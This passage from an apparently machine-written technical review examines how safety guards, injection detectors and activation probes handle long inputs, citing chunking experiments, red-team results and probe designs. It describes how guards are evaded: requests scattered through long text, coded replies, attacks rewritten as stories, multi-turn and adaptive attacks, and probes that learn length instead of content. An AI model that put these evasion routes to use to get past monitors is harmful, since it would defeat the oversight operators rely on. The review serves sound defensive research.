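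A rate this low is also hard to measure. In a sample the size of Liu's (7,504 chunks), the operator would expect no false alarms. To see about ten, the operator would have to test 2 million harmless chunks, or a billion tokens.

Calibrating on whole documents is easier. The operator collects harmless documents of similar length, runs the full splitting procedure on each and records the highest chunk score. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the score that only 1% of these documents exceed. This accounts for clustering and overlap without assuming independence. The method needs at least several hundred documents for a rate of 1% and several thousand for 0.1%, and the operator has to repeat the calibration for each range of lengths.

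Another of DeFuse's tests shows why separate ranges are needed. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* set the threshold to flag 5% of harmless emails from the company Enron, then applied it unchanged to other collections. When the researchers cropped every document to 100 words, DeFuse flagged between 3.6% and 8.5%. At full length, it flagged 46.0% of Wikipedia articles and 83.9% of government reports, whose median length was 6,690 words. The paper attributes the higher rates to the number of windows and recommends thresholds that depend on length. The number of windows is probably most of the explanation but perhaps not all of it, because DeFuse also flagged 17.7% of web pages from a collection called C4, which have about the same median length as the Enron emails.

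A length-aware threshold doesn't have to reduce detection much if the guard's scores clearly separate attacks from harmless text. On 2,000-word emails, DeFuse could catch 96.8% of the attacks without flagging any of the 500 harmless emails. Other guards may lose more detection, because this result required a threshold far above 0.5 and the test attacks came from the same generator as the training data.

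The calibration documents should be the same kind as those the guard will check. Liu found that ProtectAI v2, an older injection detector, flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs, so a threshold that works for prose could be useless for a database export.

### Chunked Detection

Chen and colleagues tested splitting as a remedy for the drop in detection on long inputs. Their method, Chunked Detection, cuts the input into non-overlapping chunks of 64, 128, 256 or 512 words and returns "unsafe" if the guard flags any chunk.

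The chunk length depends on the length of the input and on whether it is a prompt or a response. For each guard, the researchers tested every candidate chunk length, as well as not splitting, on prompts and responses of eight lengths, and kept the option with the best F1 in each case. At run time, the system first classifies the whole input and keeps the verdict if it is "unsafe", as Attention-Head Sharpening does. Otherwise it applies the option chosen for that length and type of text.

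The averages for six guards, with the same five test sets as for sharpening:

| Test set | Measure | Without splitting | With splitting | Change in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyNIAH | F1 | 64.9 | 82.0 | 16.9% to 29.4% |
| Many-shot jailbreaks | recall | 73.6 | 100.0 | not measurable |
| Harmful requests in long harmless text | recall | 65.0 | 81.3 | not measurable |
| Lengthened responses from Qwen3Guard's test set | F1 | 51.8 | 78.5 | 26.3% to 31.5% |
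| Lengthened responses from a reasoning-safety test set | F1 | 53.6 | 76.0 | 24.9% to 23.7% |

Splitting raises scores by an average of 21.8 points, compared with 12.6 for sharpening. On SafetyNIAH, F1 with splitting dropped from 85.0 at 256 words to 79.4 at 32,768 words, about an eighth of the drop without splitting.

The two test sets in the middle of the table contain only attacks. A guard that flagged every input would score 100% on both, so the perfect score on many-shot jailbreaks doesn't rule out a high rate of false alarms. These two sets carry two-fifths of the weight in the average gain. False alarms rose by 12.5 points on SafetyNIAH, where they can be measured. They fell slightly on the reasoning-safety set, probably because fewer replies were unreadable.

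Guards that already handled long text gained almost nothing from splitting. Qwen3Guard (strict) improved by 1.8 points on average, and PolyGuard lost 0.1. Qwen3Guard's scores on both sets of lengthened responses were identical with and without the method, presumably because the best setting there was not to split. The two NemotronGuard models each gained 40 points, Llama Guard 3 gained 26, and YuFeng-XGuard gained 23. Most of YuFeng-XGuard's gain came from many-shot jailbreaks, where its recall rose from 10.6% to 100%. Most of its replies on that set had been unreadable, so splitting seems to have fixed its output format as much as its detection.

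Length-based settings contributed little of the improvement. The average over the five test sets was 61.8 without splitting, 82.2 with the single best fixed setting for each guard, and 83.6 with the full system. An operator who picked one sensible chunk length would have gotten most of the benefit. The kind of text mattered slightly more than its length, mainly because separate settings for responses added 2.7 points on the reasoning-safety set.

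Splitting also helped with filler other than Wikipedia text. F1 rose from 47.0 to 71.0 with conversations, from 67.9 to 80.0 with source code and from 57.4 to 74.1 with Chinese text.

### Choosing a chunk length

Shorter chunks reduce dilution. A 50-token passage fills about 10% of a 512-token chunk and 39% of a 128-token one. But a 100,000-token input gives 782 chunks of 128 tokens instead of 196, so there are four times as many chances of a false alarm. Each chunk also contains less context, and F5 warns that small chunks might miss something important for that reason. (Harm that only emerges when several chunks are read together is a separate problem.)

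Chen and colleagues measured the effect of chunk length for the same six guards. These are the results for their longest inputs, of 32,768 words:

| Chunk length (words) | Chunks | Harmless inputs flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 1 | 15.8% | 40.2 |
| 512 | 64 | 34.9% | 77.5 |
| 256 | 128 | 45.4% | 78.1 |
| 128 | 256 | 57.7% | 77.4 |
| 64 | 512 | 75.5% | 76.1 |

Chunk length barely changes F1, but the share of harmless inputs flagged more than doubles between the longest chunks and the shortest. This increase has little effect on F1 because only 42% of the test inputs are harmless and can raise false alarms. The averages imply that the guards caught very roughly 80% of unsafe inputs with 512-word chunks and 95% with 64-word chunks.

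In 1,000 documents of this length, 10 of them unsafe, a classifier using 512-word chunks would find about 8 of the unsafe ones and flag about 346 harmless ones. With 64-word chunks, it would find 9 or 10 and flag about 747 harmless ones. Few operators would accept either result, and most would not consider one or two more detections worth 400 more false alarms.

False alarms rise more slowly than they would if each chunk independently had the guards' 14.2% false-alarm rate on short inputs. Much of that rate is due to the harmless needles, which come from safety benchmarks and can look dangerous. Each input has only one needle, and the rest is the pre-filtered Wikipedia text, so false-alarm rates on ordinary documents could well be higher.

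Splitting does not help on short inputs. On 256-word inputs, the guards had an F1 of 82.7 without splitting, higher than with any chunk length. Chunks of 128 words were best for inputs of 1,024 to 16,384 words, and chunks of 256 words were best for inputs of 32,768 words, though by margins of less than one point over the next best chunk length.

The evidence is less encouraging for prompt injection. Liu and colleagues split LongPIBench's documents into segments and called a document malicious if the detector flagged any segment, however many there were. With smaller segments, most detectors missed a smaller share of injections, but false alarms rose substantially. No detector reached a good balance between the two errors at any segment size. Liu and colleagues conclude that splitting alone doesn't make existing detectors reliable on long documents.

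## Meaning that is lost between chunks

Chen and colleagues inserted passages that were each unsafe on their own into their long inputs, so a guard could recognise one from a single chunk that contained all or most of it. Their benchmark has no inputs whose meaning depends on two distant parts of the text, so their 21.8-point gain from splitting doesn't measure how much meaning splitting loses.

### Different documents, same scores

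Call the guard g, the chunks c1 to cN and the aggregation rule A. A system that splits its input computes

verdict = A( g(c1), g(c2), ..., g(cN) )

The guard scores each chunk separately, and A receives only the N scores. Two documents with the same list of scores therefore get the same verdict, whichever rule the operator picks. This is also true if a trained model combines the scores and receives nothing else.

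A classifier that scores each chunk separately can miss a risk that appears only when two chunks are read together. Suppose page 2 of an inspector's report on a rented flat describes an object on the hallway wall, and page 42 includes the tenant's question "Can I take it down before my guests arrive?" In one version of the report the object is a bookshelf, and in the other it is a smoke alarm. Anyone who had read the whole report would answer the question differently in each version. But the description of the smoke alarm is as harmless as that of the bookshelf, and the chunk with the question is identical in both versions. If every chunk scores 0.02, the maximum, mean and top-k mean are 0.02 for both versions.

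Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, studied this loss on ordinary long-text tasks, with no guards involved. They call it task noise, and separate it from two other losses: a model's growing confusion as its input gets longer, and mistakes in merging the partial results. They define fidelity as the share of the ideal score that remains after each step, so that

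system fidelity = task fidelity × aggregator fidelity × model fidelity

If splitting alone leaves 60% of the ideal score, and the model and the merging step each keep 95% of what remains, the system ends up with about 54%. A better model and a perfect merging step would raise that to at most 60%.

The researchers split inputs of 128,000 tokens into chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. Splitting made little difference when the task was to look up a value in a list, and it helped with answering questions, summarising and finding the k-th smallest number. It failed, and performance stayed low, when the model had to identify a character whose name the researchers had masked in a script, using clues spread through the whole text. Searching for one self-contained dangerous passage is probably similar to the lookup task, while judging what a long document is for may be closer to the script task.

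*Prompt Overflow* (May 2026) found that a safety classifier that scans a long input one window at a time can miss a request spread across it.

### Passages that look alarming alone

Missing context also causes false alarms. In a crime novel, a poisoner may spend a page boasting to the detective about the murder. A security textbook may reproduce a fraudulent email, or an attempt to override an AI system's instructions, so that readers can recognise one. A 512-token chunk holds about 380 words, so it can consist entirely of the boast or the quoted email, with the title and the author's explanation in other chunks.

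A higher threshold doesn't solve this, because the textbook's example can match a real attack word for word, and the guard must give identical text the same score. Llama Prompt Guard 2 labels text by whether it explicitly tries to override instructions, so a quoted example meets its definition even though the book is harmless. Under the any-chunk rule, that one page is enough to flag the whole book.

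An operator could send the document's title and type with each chunk, which takes only a few tokens. However, the title usually comes from the same person as the text, so calling a document a "security textbook" doesn't prove that it is one. Context can also sway a guard even when it doesn't explain what the user meant. For example, when She and colleagues added encyclopaedia passages to requests, verdicts shifted towards "safe" on both harmful and harmless requests.

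Of the guards tested, Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict most often on harmful requests and least often on harmless ones. An operator who tested only whether extra context reduced false alarms would therefore misjudge how much that context affects verdicts on harmful requests.

### What overlap can repair

Overlap between chunks keeps together a sentence or paragraph that a boundary would otherwise cut in two. But even the maximum overlap, where each 512-token window starts one token after the previous one, only guarantees that any 512 consecutive tokens appear together. At Anthropic's estimate of tokens per PDF page, the smoke alarm and the question about it are 60,000 to 120,000 tokens apart, the length of about 117 to 234 chunks.

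*LLMs for LLMs* (2025), a paper on processing long legal texts with language models, notes that these texts often cross-refer between sections and that cutting them can split key context. It proposes creating an extra chunk for each neighbouring pair, made from the end of one and the beginning of the next. This rejoins a clause that the cut divided, but if clause 31 depends on a definition in clause 2, the two remain in separate chunks.

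Xu and colleagues also tried overlapping chunks by 1,000 tokens, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on their 128,000-token tasks. The benefits were mixed and mostly small.

### When the reply brings the parts together

The protected model reads the whole input, and its reply often brings together information that was spread across the input. A reply to the tenant might be "No, leave the smoke alarm up while people are staying." That sentence mentions the smoke alarm and advises against removing it, so a guard that reads the reply doesn't have to find page 2.

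Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Constitutional Classifiers++* on systems that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The older system had one classifier for the input and a smaller one that read only the reply. Testers had got past it by scattering the parts of a request through a longer text, and by getting replies that were hard to interpret without the input.

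The researchers replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It judges the input first, then judges the reply together with the input after each batch of tokens the protected model writes. It reuses its earlier computations on the input, which limits the compute needed for the repeated checks. The researchers found that scattered requests often became detectable once the model began to reply, because the reply put the parts back together. Replies in coded language were also easier to recognise when judged alongside the input that had set up the code.

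To compare the systems, they invited people to look for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight weapons-related questions. They counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if, on more than five of the questions, it produced an answer that met at least half as many grading criteria as one from a model without safeguards.

| System | Protected model | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries |
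|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and reply classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 |
| One exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 |

Four of the 13 methods against the older system worked on all eight questions, and the testers reported that finding one took 27 hours on average. Testers found only one such method against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

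The exchange classifier uses about 50% more compute than the older pair because a larger model reads the replies. The version with two exchange classifiers uses much less, since the second checks only what the first flags. The single exchange classifier also refused less ordinary traffic than the older pair (0.038% against 0.073%), although the researchers had set both systems to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of conversations. This fits the idea that context helps a classifier recognise harmless text as well as harmful text.

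The exchange classifier's low count of two vulnerabilities could be due to chance. If the systems were equally vulnerable and the 15 discoveries had fallen at random across the combined 921,000 queries, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer about a quarter of the time. The third row makes chance a less likely explanation, but the researchers changed the questions and the testers' payments for that round, and used newer classifiers. Expert testers outside the programme later found methods that worked on all the questions against that version too, using automated tools and substantial effort.

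The systems also guarded different models. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this matters much, because earlier work found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. They may be right, but the protected model does affect the text an exchange classifier judges. When She and colleagues varied which model wrote the answers, two versions of Llama Guard changed the fewest verdicts on replies from Google's Gemma 7B, while gpt-oss-20b changed the most on replies from that same model.

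The two systems also used classifiers of different sizes to read the reply. The older one used a small internal model, and the newer one used a classifier built on Claude Haiku 3.5. Some of the improvement may come from the better model, and the paper doesn't separate this from the effect of adding the input.

The experiment's main limitation for systems that split documents is that the older input classifier also read the whole input. The results are evidence that scattered meaning is hard to catch in the input and easier to catch in the reply. I expect a guard that scores isolated chunks to do worse on scattered requests than one that reads everything, but the experiment didn't measure how much worse.

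An operator with a small guard can still use part of this approach by checking the reply together with the user's question, and leaving out the long document if it doesn't fit. Cunningham and colleagues used their standard input classifier as the exchange classifier, with no special training. Other designs may transfer less well. For example, kNNGuard's similarity scores were near chance at telling whether an answer agreed with its source passage. Cunningham and colleagues' red-team questions asked for written answers, so they didn't test assistants that send email or change records, where the guard would check the proposed action instead of a reply.

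### Guards with longer windows

The simplest remedy is to use larger chunks. By Anthropic's estimate of tokens per page, a guard built on ModernBERT, with a window of about 8,000 tokens, can read three to five PDF pages at once, while a 512-token encoder can read only a fraction of a page. The larger window is enough to keep a quoted email with the paragraph that introduces it. But reading page 2 and page 42 together takes a window of over 60,000 tokens, and a guard that reads that much at once is subject to the dilution that splitting was meant to avoid.

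Xu and colleagues' results suggest that chunks of intermediate length work best. For question answering and summarising over 128,000 tokens, the best chunk length was 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, depending on the model and the task. One Llama model scored 0.55 on questions with chunks of 2,000 tokens and 0.63 with chunks of 16,000. These were general-purpose models, so the best length for a guard could be quite different.

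*AprielGuard* reports the closest comparison for guards, using its long logs of AI agents at work. For Prompt Guard 2, the researchers split the logs into overlapping chunks and used the highest chunk score.

| Guard | Attacks caught | Attack-free logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 86M, in chunks | 75% | 71% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 82% | 90% |
| AprielGuard 8B | 91% | 1% |

On public attack benchmarks, where most texts are short, Prompt Guard 2 flagged 17% of the harmless examples. One would expect splitting to cause a rise like the one to 71%, because it creates many chances for error and commands can look suspicious without the task they belong to. But there are other possible causes. Granite Guardian, a guard from IBM, raised even more false alarms, though the paper describes no splitting for it, and the guards also differ in size and training. Running AprielGuard on both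 chunks and whole logs would have isolated the effect of splitting.

AprielGuard includes a separate test on long documents, meant to check whether the guard could identify harm that depends on cross-references or unfolds gradually. The guard caught 96% of the unsafe content. But the paper reports only one overall result for each type of risk, so readers can't tell how many of the 282 inputs required reading distant parts together, or how the guard did on those.

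### Summaries and second passes

A guard with a short window could carry some context forward in a short running summary of the document, which a language model updates after each chunk and the guard reads with the next one. If the summary includes "the object in the hallway is a smoke alarm", the question on page 42 becomes clear.

The running summary of earlier chunks has to fit in the window, so a 100-token summary leaves a 512-token encoder 412 tokens for the text. The chunks must also be processed in order, which loses the speed of scanning them in parallel. The summariser has to choose what to keep from page 2 before it has read page 42, and it may drop a detail that matters later, such as a smoke alarm listed among two hundred items in a report. Early chunks are still classified before later ones are read, so a murder at the start of a novel would have to be classified again once the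 summary showed that the text was fiction. There seem to be no published measurements of a safety guard that works this way.

Another option is to process every chunk first and then judge the results together. This can work only if the first pass returns more than a score. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the task of finding the second-smallest number in a long list. Suppose one chunk contains 3, 8 and 9 and another contains 5, 6 and 7. If the first pass returns only the second-smallest number from each chunk, the model that merges the results receives 8 and 6, but not the right answer, 5. If the first pass returns the two smallest from each chunk, the merging model receives 3, 8, 5 and 6 and can find the answer.

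In Xu and colleagues' system, a planning model rewrites the workers' instructions in this way. On the number task and on question answering, this clearly beat instructions that asked each worker to solve its own part in isolation. A guard could similarly return a note about each chunk, such as what objects it describes and which questions it leaves open, and a second model could judge the notes together. This would be harder than the number task, where it is clear what the merging step needs, because the guard would have to predict which ordinary details will matter later. On the masked-character task, the researchers conclude that the merging step would have needed nearly the entire input again.

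Anthropic describes a related method on its Alignment Science blog for monitoring Claude's computer use. The system summarises individual interactions, then summarises those summaries, to find harm that is visible only in aggregate. For example, a request to click a button on a website could be part of a software test or of a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and one click isn't enough to tell which. This is the same problem as with pages of a long document, except that the parts are separate interactions.

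An independent test of such monitoring was less encouraging. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tested language models, some using hierarchical summaries, as monitors of agents that operate a computer, and found these agents substantially harder to monitor than chatbots. Neither piece of work tests the method on a single long document, so its value there is still uncertain.

### Checks on the whole conversation

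Meaning can also be spread over the turns of a conversation, and several guards take earlier turns as input. *TRACE* (2026) adapts Llama Guard 3 to read the full conversation after each reply. The guard is prompted to judge only the last message, but to count a harmless-looking message as unsafe if the conversation is heading towards harm. If the guard flags the reply, a generic refusal replaces it. AprielGuard also reads the conversation and judges its latest messages.

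There is more evidence that such checks are needed than that they work. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested three open models on two harmful objectives. The models responded safely at high rates on the first turn, but the rate fell to as low as 15% in longer conversations. The paper recommends safeguards that assess risk across turns, but it measured the models' replies and did not test any safeguards.

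*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) notes that the makers of existing conversation guards haven't reported measures that follow a whole conversation on a benchmark where all conversations are the same length. If the harmful conversations in a test were longer than the harmless ones, a guard could score well by reacting to length. The paper found a length problem in one existing set of conversations and didn't use it for its main comparison.

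A conversation-level check also adds nothing when a long document arrives in a single message. If the message is too long for the guard's window, the software still has to cut it, and the smoke alarm and the question end up in different chunks. The check helps only when the material arrives over several turns that all fit in the guard's window.

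## Detectors that read the protected model's own activations

Before the protected model starts to reply, it processes the whole document and computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. An activation probe classifies those numbers instead of the text. The probe has no context window of its own, so it doesn't require truncating the document or splitting it into chunks.

Language models process text in a stack of layers, and each layer gives every token a new list of numbers. A probe usually reads these numbers from one layer near the middle. Kramár and colleagues used the layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used layer 31 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

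A probe also avoids any mismatch between the guard's input and the model's input, because it uses the model's own activations. In principle this covers page images as well, although the tests described below all use text. Each token's activations can carry information from earlier tokens, so the activations for a question on page 42 may reflect what page 2 described. Because these models process tokens in order, the activations on page 2 contain no information about page 42.

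The main restriction on these detectors is that they need access to the model's activations. A company that calls a model over the internet can't see them, so it depends on whatever probes the provider runs. Google has put probes into its public Gemini service to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports that Anthropic runs prompt-injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products.

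### How an average hides a short passage

The simplest probe learns one weight for each number in a token's activations. Multiplying the activations x by the weights w and adding up the results gives the token a score, written w · x. The mean linear probe averages these scores over all n tokens:

f = (1/n) × sum over j of (w · x_j)

Suppose a positive result means "unsafe", and a 10,000-token input contains a 50-token unsafe passage. The probe judges every token correctly, giving +4 to each of the 50 and −1 to each of the other 9,950. The average is

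(50 × 4 − 9,950 × 1) / 10,000 = −0.975

A harmless input would score −1, so the two are almost indistinguishable. With these token scores, the probe detects the passage only in inputs shorter than 250 tokens. But a ten-token window over the passage averages +4, however long the document is.

The same dilution weakens text classifiers, but in a mean probe it happens in the last step, which the designer can replace.

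### Other ways to combine the tokens

Kramár and colleagues compared several replacements. Most first pass each token's activations, x_j, through a small neural network to get a shorter list, y_j, and then add up the results of several "heads", each of which detects its own pattern.

An attention probe gives the tokens unequal weights. Each head h has one learned list, q_h, that sets how much a token counts, and another, v_h, that scores it:

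f = sum over h of [ sum over j of e^(q_h · y_j) × (v_h · y_j) ] / [ sum over j of e^(q_h · y_j) ]

If one attention head in the example gives the 50 unsafe tokens a score of 4 and the filler a score of 0, the unsafe passage gets 21.5% of the weight instead of 0.5%. The result rises from −0.975 to about +0.08, just enough to flag the input. If the input grows to a million tokens, the passage's weight drops to about 0.3% and the result to −0.99. The attention probe can therefore handle more filler than the mean, but it also misses the passage when the input is long enough.

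MultiMax drops the averaging. Each head takes the score of the single highest token:

f = sum over h of max over j of (v_h · y_j)

With one head, the example scores +4 at any length.

The maximum of rolling means is a compromise. McKenzie and colleagues introduced it as a plain average over a sliding window, with the highest window deciding the result. Kramár and colleagues combined it with attention weights, using a window of w = 10 tokens and, by default, ten heads. For the window that ends at token t, a head computes

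m_t = [ sum of a_j × (v · y_j) ] / [ sum of a_j ], for j from t − w + 1 to t

where a_j is the attention weight of token j. The output is the highest m_t. Each a_j is a share of the attention over the whole input, but the division cancels the total, so only the ten tokens in the window affect m_t. Filler elsewhere can't dilute it.

The window also protects against a single misjudged token. If one harmless token scores +8 and its nine neighbours score −1 each, MultiMax returns +8, while an equally weighted window returns −0.1 and lets the text through.

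None of these rules needs to keep a million activations in memory. Kramár and colleagues show that an attention probe can update its result as each token arrives, storing only two numbers per head, the current average A and the running total Z of the e^(q · y) terms. For a new token with attention score s and value v:

- new Z = Z + e^s
- b = e^s / new Z
- new A = A + b × (v − A)

The rolling version must also store the last ten tokens' scores and the highest window score so far. Its computation therefore grows in proportion to the length of the input.

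### Tests on inputs of nearly a million tokens

The training data consisted of 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless ones and 41 multi-turn attacks. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data, which they also used to set its threshold. The validation data for the probes had no long inputs.

They then tested on inputs averaging more than 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's limit. For the harmless set, they took real coding requests with personal details removed and asked Gemini to name public code repositories on related subjects. They added code from those repositories before or after each request until the prompt was nearly full. For the attack set, they surrounded harmful requests with code in a similar way, placing the request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.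 Each request is a tiny share of its input, so this is about as severe a test of dilution as current models allow.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0% | 82.1% |
| MultiMax, 10 heads | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Exponential moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
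| AlphaEvolve's probe | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| Maximum of rolling means (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as classifier | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The exponential moving average probe is a linear probe that keeps a running average in which each new token counts for half, and takes the highest value reached. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to write and improve programs, tried about 2,500 probe designs and arrived at one similar to MultiMax without being given that design. The search used some long inputs as feedback, so its result is weaker evidence that a design can generalise from short text alone.

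The mean probe was only about five points worse than the best probe in the table on short attacks, but it missed nearly all the long ones. Evaluating it on ordinary prompts would have given little reason to expect this failure.

The mean probe and the 20-head MultiMax fail in opposite ways, as the mean and the maximum of chunk scores do, but a long input has far more tokens than chunks. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, about 0.1% of harmless 1,000-token inputs contain such a token, compared with about 59% of harmless 900,000-token inputs. A threshold chosen on short prompts is therefore too low for a maximum over a million tokens, and summing twenty maxima probably makes the problem worse.

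(Kramár and colleagues write that attention probes over-trigger on long inputs. Their results show the reverse, since the attention probe flagged none of the harmless long inputs and missed most of the attacks.)

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Kramár and colleagues repeated the comparison, giving missed attacks a fifth of their earlier weight when choosing thresholds. The 20-head MultiMax then flagged 23.4% of harmless long inputs and missed 0.9% of attacks, so it was still unusable. The selected probe flagged only 0.4% but missed 10.0%. The mean probe missed every attack. Giving the mean probe a separate, lower threshold for long inputs would probably not work, because in the worked example that threshold would have to fall between −1 and −0.975, and the scores of two harmless documents probably differ by more than that.

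MultiMax's results also varied widely between random starting points in training. The 82.1% shows what can go wrong, but another team could get a very different rate.

The attack set is smaller than the 1,718 long attacks the paper lists in its test split. The paper also reports that 1,711 of the 2,147 attacks collected overlapped with the short training prompts, and that only 436 remained after filtering. The percentages for long attacks in the table above all correspond to whole numbers out of 231. If the test used 231 long attacks, the selected probe missed 7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14, a difference that could be partly chance. The mean probe missed 229, and chance could not explain a gap that large.

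All the padding was code, and the harmful requests were about cyberattacks. Such a request might be easier for a probe to detect in a repository than in a long report on network security, where the surrounding text also discusses attacks. The selected probe flagged 6.7% of short harmless prompts that resemble attacks, about ten times its rate on ordinary short traffic. A long document full of such passages would create many chances for a false positive, and the long harmless set doesn't test this.

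### Training on long inputs

Length also stopped being a serious problem when Kramár and colleagues trained an attention probe on long inputs. It missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long inputs, compared with 87.9% and 0% for the attention probe trained on short text. (These two rates don't fit the counts behind the other results, so the researchers may have tested this probe on a different sample.)

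This shows that the attention formula can handle a million tokens if its weights are extreme enough. In the worked example, an attention score of 4 gave the passage 0.3% of the weight in a million-token input. With a score of 12, the passage would get 89% and the probe would return about +3.5. Training on short examples never requires the probe to learn such a large gap. AprielGuard's good result on long text supports the same conclusion.

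Training these detectors on long prompts is expensive because the activations take up so much memory. If each token's activations consisted of 4,096 two-byte numbers, one million-token prompt would take up about 8 GB, and training needs many prompts. The activations for the whole set of long training prompts didn't fit in the memory of Google's accelerator chips, even on a large cluster. The researchers had to build a system that moved data in and out of that memory during training, which made training 22 times as expensive.

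Training on long inputs takes 22 times the resources. That might be acceptable for a single probe, since probes need few resources to train. But the researchers trained each design a hundred times and used an automated search to try thousands of designs, so the increase matters a great deal. The selected rolling probe never trained on a long input, yet its missed-attack rate was within two percentage points of that of the probe trained on long inputs, and its false-alarm rate was almost the same. On these tests, a team that already has a rolling design would gain little from training on long inputs.

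### Attacks written to get past the detector

A probe that handles long inputs isn't necessarily robust to deliberate evasion. In one test, Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each short attack as part of a story. To exclude rewrites that had become harmless, they counted only those for which the protected model's reply was at least as harmful as an unrestricted Gemini's reply to the original request.

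The selected probe missed 42.5% of the rewritten attacks, compared with 8.6% of plain short ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7% of the rewritten attacks. The probe trained on long inputs missed 35.5%, so training on long inputs didn't solve the problem. The selected probe also missed 26% of attacks that develop over several turns.

Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps adjusting to the defence, and they cite work arguing that doing so may be impossible. The rewritten attacks were also all short, so there are no results here for attacks that are both long and adapted to the probe. An attacker with access to the model's internals could search for inputs whose activations look harmless. Kale and Vishwanath also acknowledge this risk but did not test it.

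### When an average works better

As with chunk scores, taking the maximum can do worse when the evidence is spread through the whole text. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on synthetic conversations to recognise "high-stakes" ones, such as those in which a user asks for medical advice that could lead to serious harm. They then tested the probes on six other datasets. The mean, attention and softmax probes did best (softmax weights each token by its own score), while the probes that used the maximum or the maximum of rolling means did consistently well on only one dataset. They argue that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it, so keeping only the highest score discards useful evidence.

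Kramár and colleagues found something similar when training and test data came from the same source. On a set of public classification tasks, a plain attention probe was among the best designs, and variants that used maxima were slightly worse.

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compared ways of reading activations on texts of at most 512 tokens. Reading only the last token worked best, with an average AUROC of 0.952 across 20 subject areas. Taking the maximum across tokens lowered the AUROC by 0.067, and averaging over all tokens lowered it by 0.099. A short text contains little that could dilute the signal, and the last token's activations can include information from every earlier token.

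On longer text the last token loses this advantage, at least in the related task of detecting invented facts in models' answers. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), detectors that read all the tokens beat those that read one fixed position, and taking the maximum across tokens gave the best average result in every setting. On one model, Mistral-Nemo, the maximum's lead over the mean grew from 8.1 points with answers of up to 256 tokens to 12.1 points with answers of up to 1,024.

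These results agree reasonably well after accounting for the type of harm. A designer who needs to detect both types could use a softer rule, like the one in the probe that Cunningham and colleagues designed for Anthropic's classifiers. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes how this probe averages the scores within each sliding window, then takes a weighted average of the windows in which the highest-scoring ones count most. Several suspicious windows therefore raise the final score more than one does. How this rule behaves at a million tokens is unknown, but because the weights come from a softmax, very many harmless windows could in principle dilute the score.

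### When a probe learns the length itself

A probe can also go wrong on long inputs by using length as a clue. Kale and Vishwanath tested this with AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, and six open models of 8 to 31 billion parameters. Injection probes are usually trained on runs in which an agent was attacked, with the moment just after the agent reads the planted instruction labeled positive and all other moments labeled negative.

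The planted instruction makes the tool output longer and arrives at predictable points in the conversation. Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple classifier on seven numbers, four about position in the conversation and three about text length. It reached an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.98 without using the text itself or the activations. A probe with a similar score might therefore have learned little about injections.

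To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment in a run of the same task without the planted text. In applications the probes were trained on, standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins at the default threshold. They also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like the attacks.

Adding such twins and harmless notices to the training data reduced these rates to 17% and 11%. The probe could no longer rely on position or formatting, because the harmless examples now shared these features with the attacks. With a threshold set on normal traffic from the training applications, the improved probe caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 79% for the standard probe. Most of this gain came from a different training method, not from the new examples.

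The probe's results were more mixed in applications it had never seen. It flagged only 6% of clean twins, but at the default threshold it caught 58% of attacks written as plain text without special formatting, compared with 95% for the standard probe. The standard probe's rate was high partly because it readily flagged all text, including clean text. Even so, moving a probe trained on banking tools to an email assistant without retesting the threshold would be risky.

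The agents' contexts in this study had at most 32,000 tokens, so the results don't show what happens at a million. The study's lesson for building long-input tests is that a detector can score well by measuring length if the attacked documents are longer than the harmless ones, or if the planted text always makes a document longer. Kramár and colleagues padded both harmless and harmful requests to nearly the maximum length, so overall length, at least, did little to distinguish them.

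### kNNGuard and activations that drift

The probes described so far all need training. *kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) proposes a detector that does not. The operator supplies 50 safe and 50 unsafe labelled examples. According to its developers, changing the policy takes less than ten seconds because the operator only replaces the examples.

Ronchetti describes the steps for its activation branch, which works alongside the text encoder:

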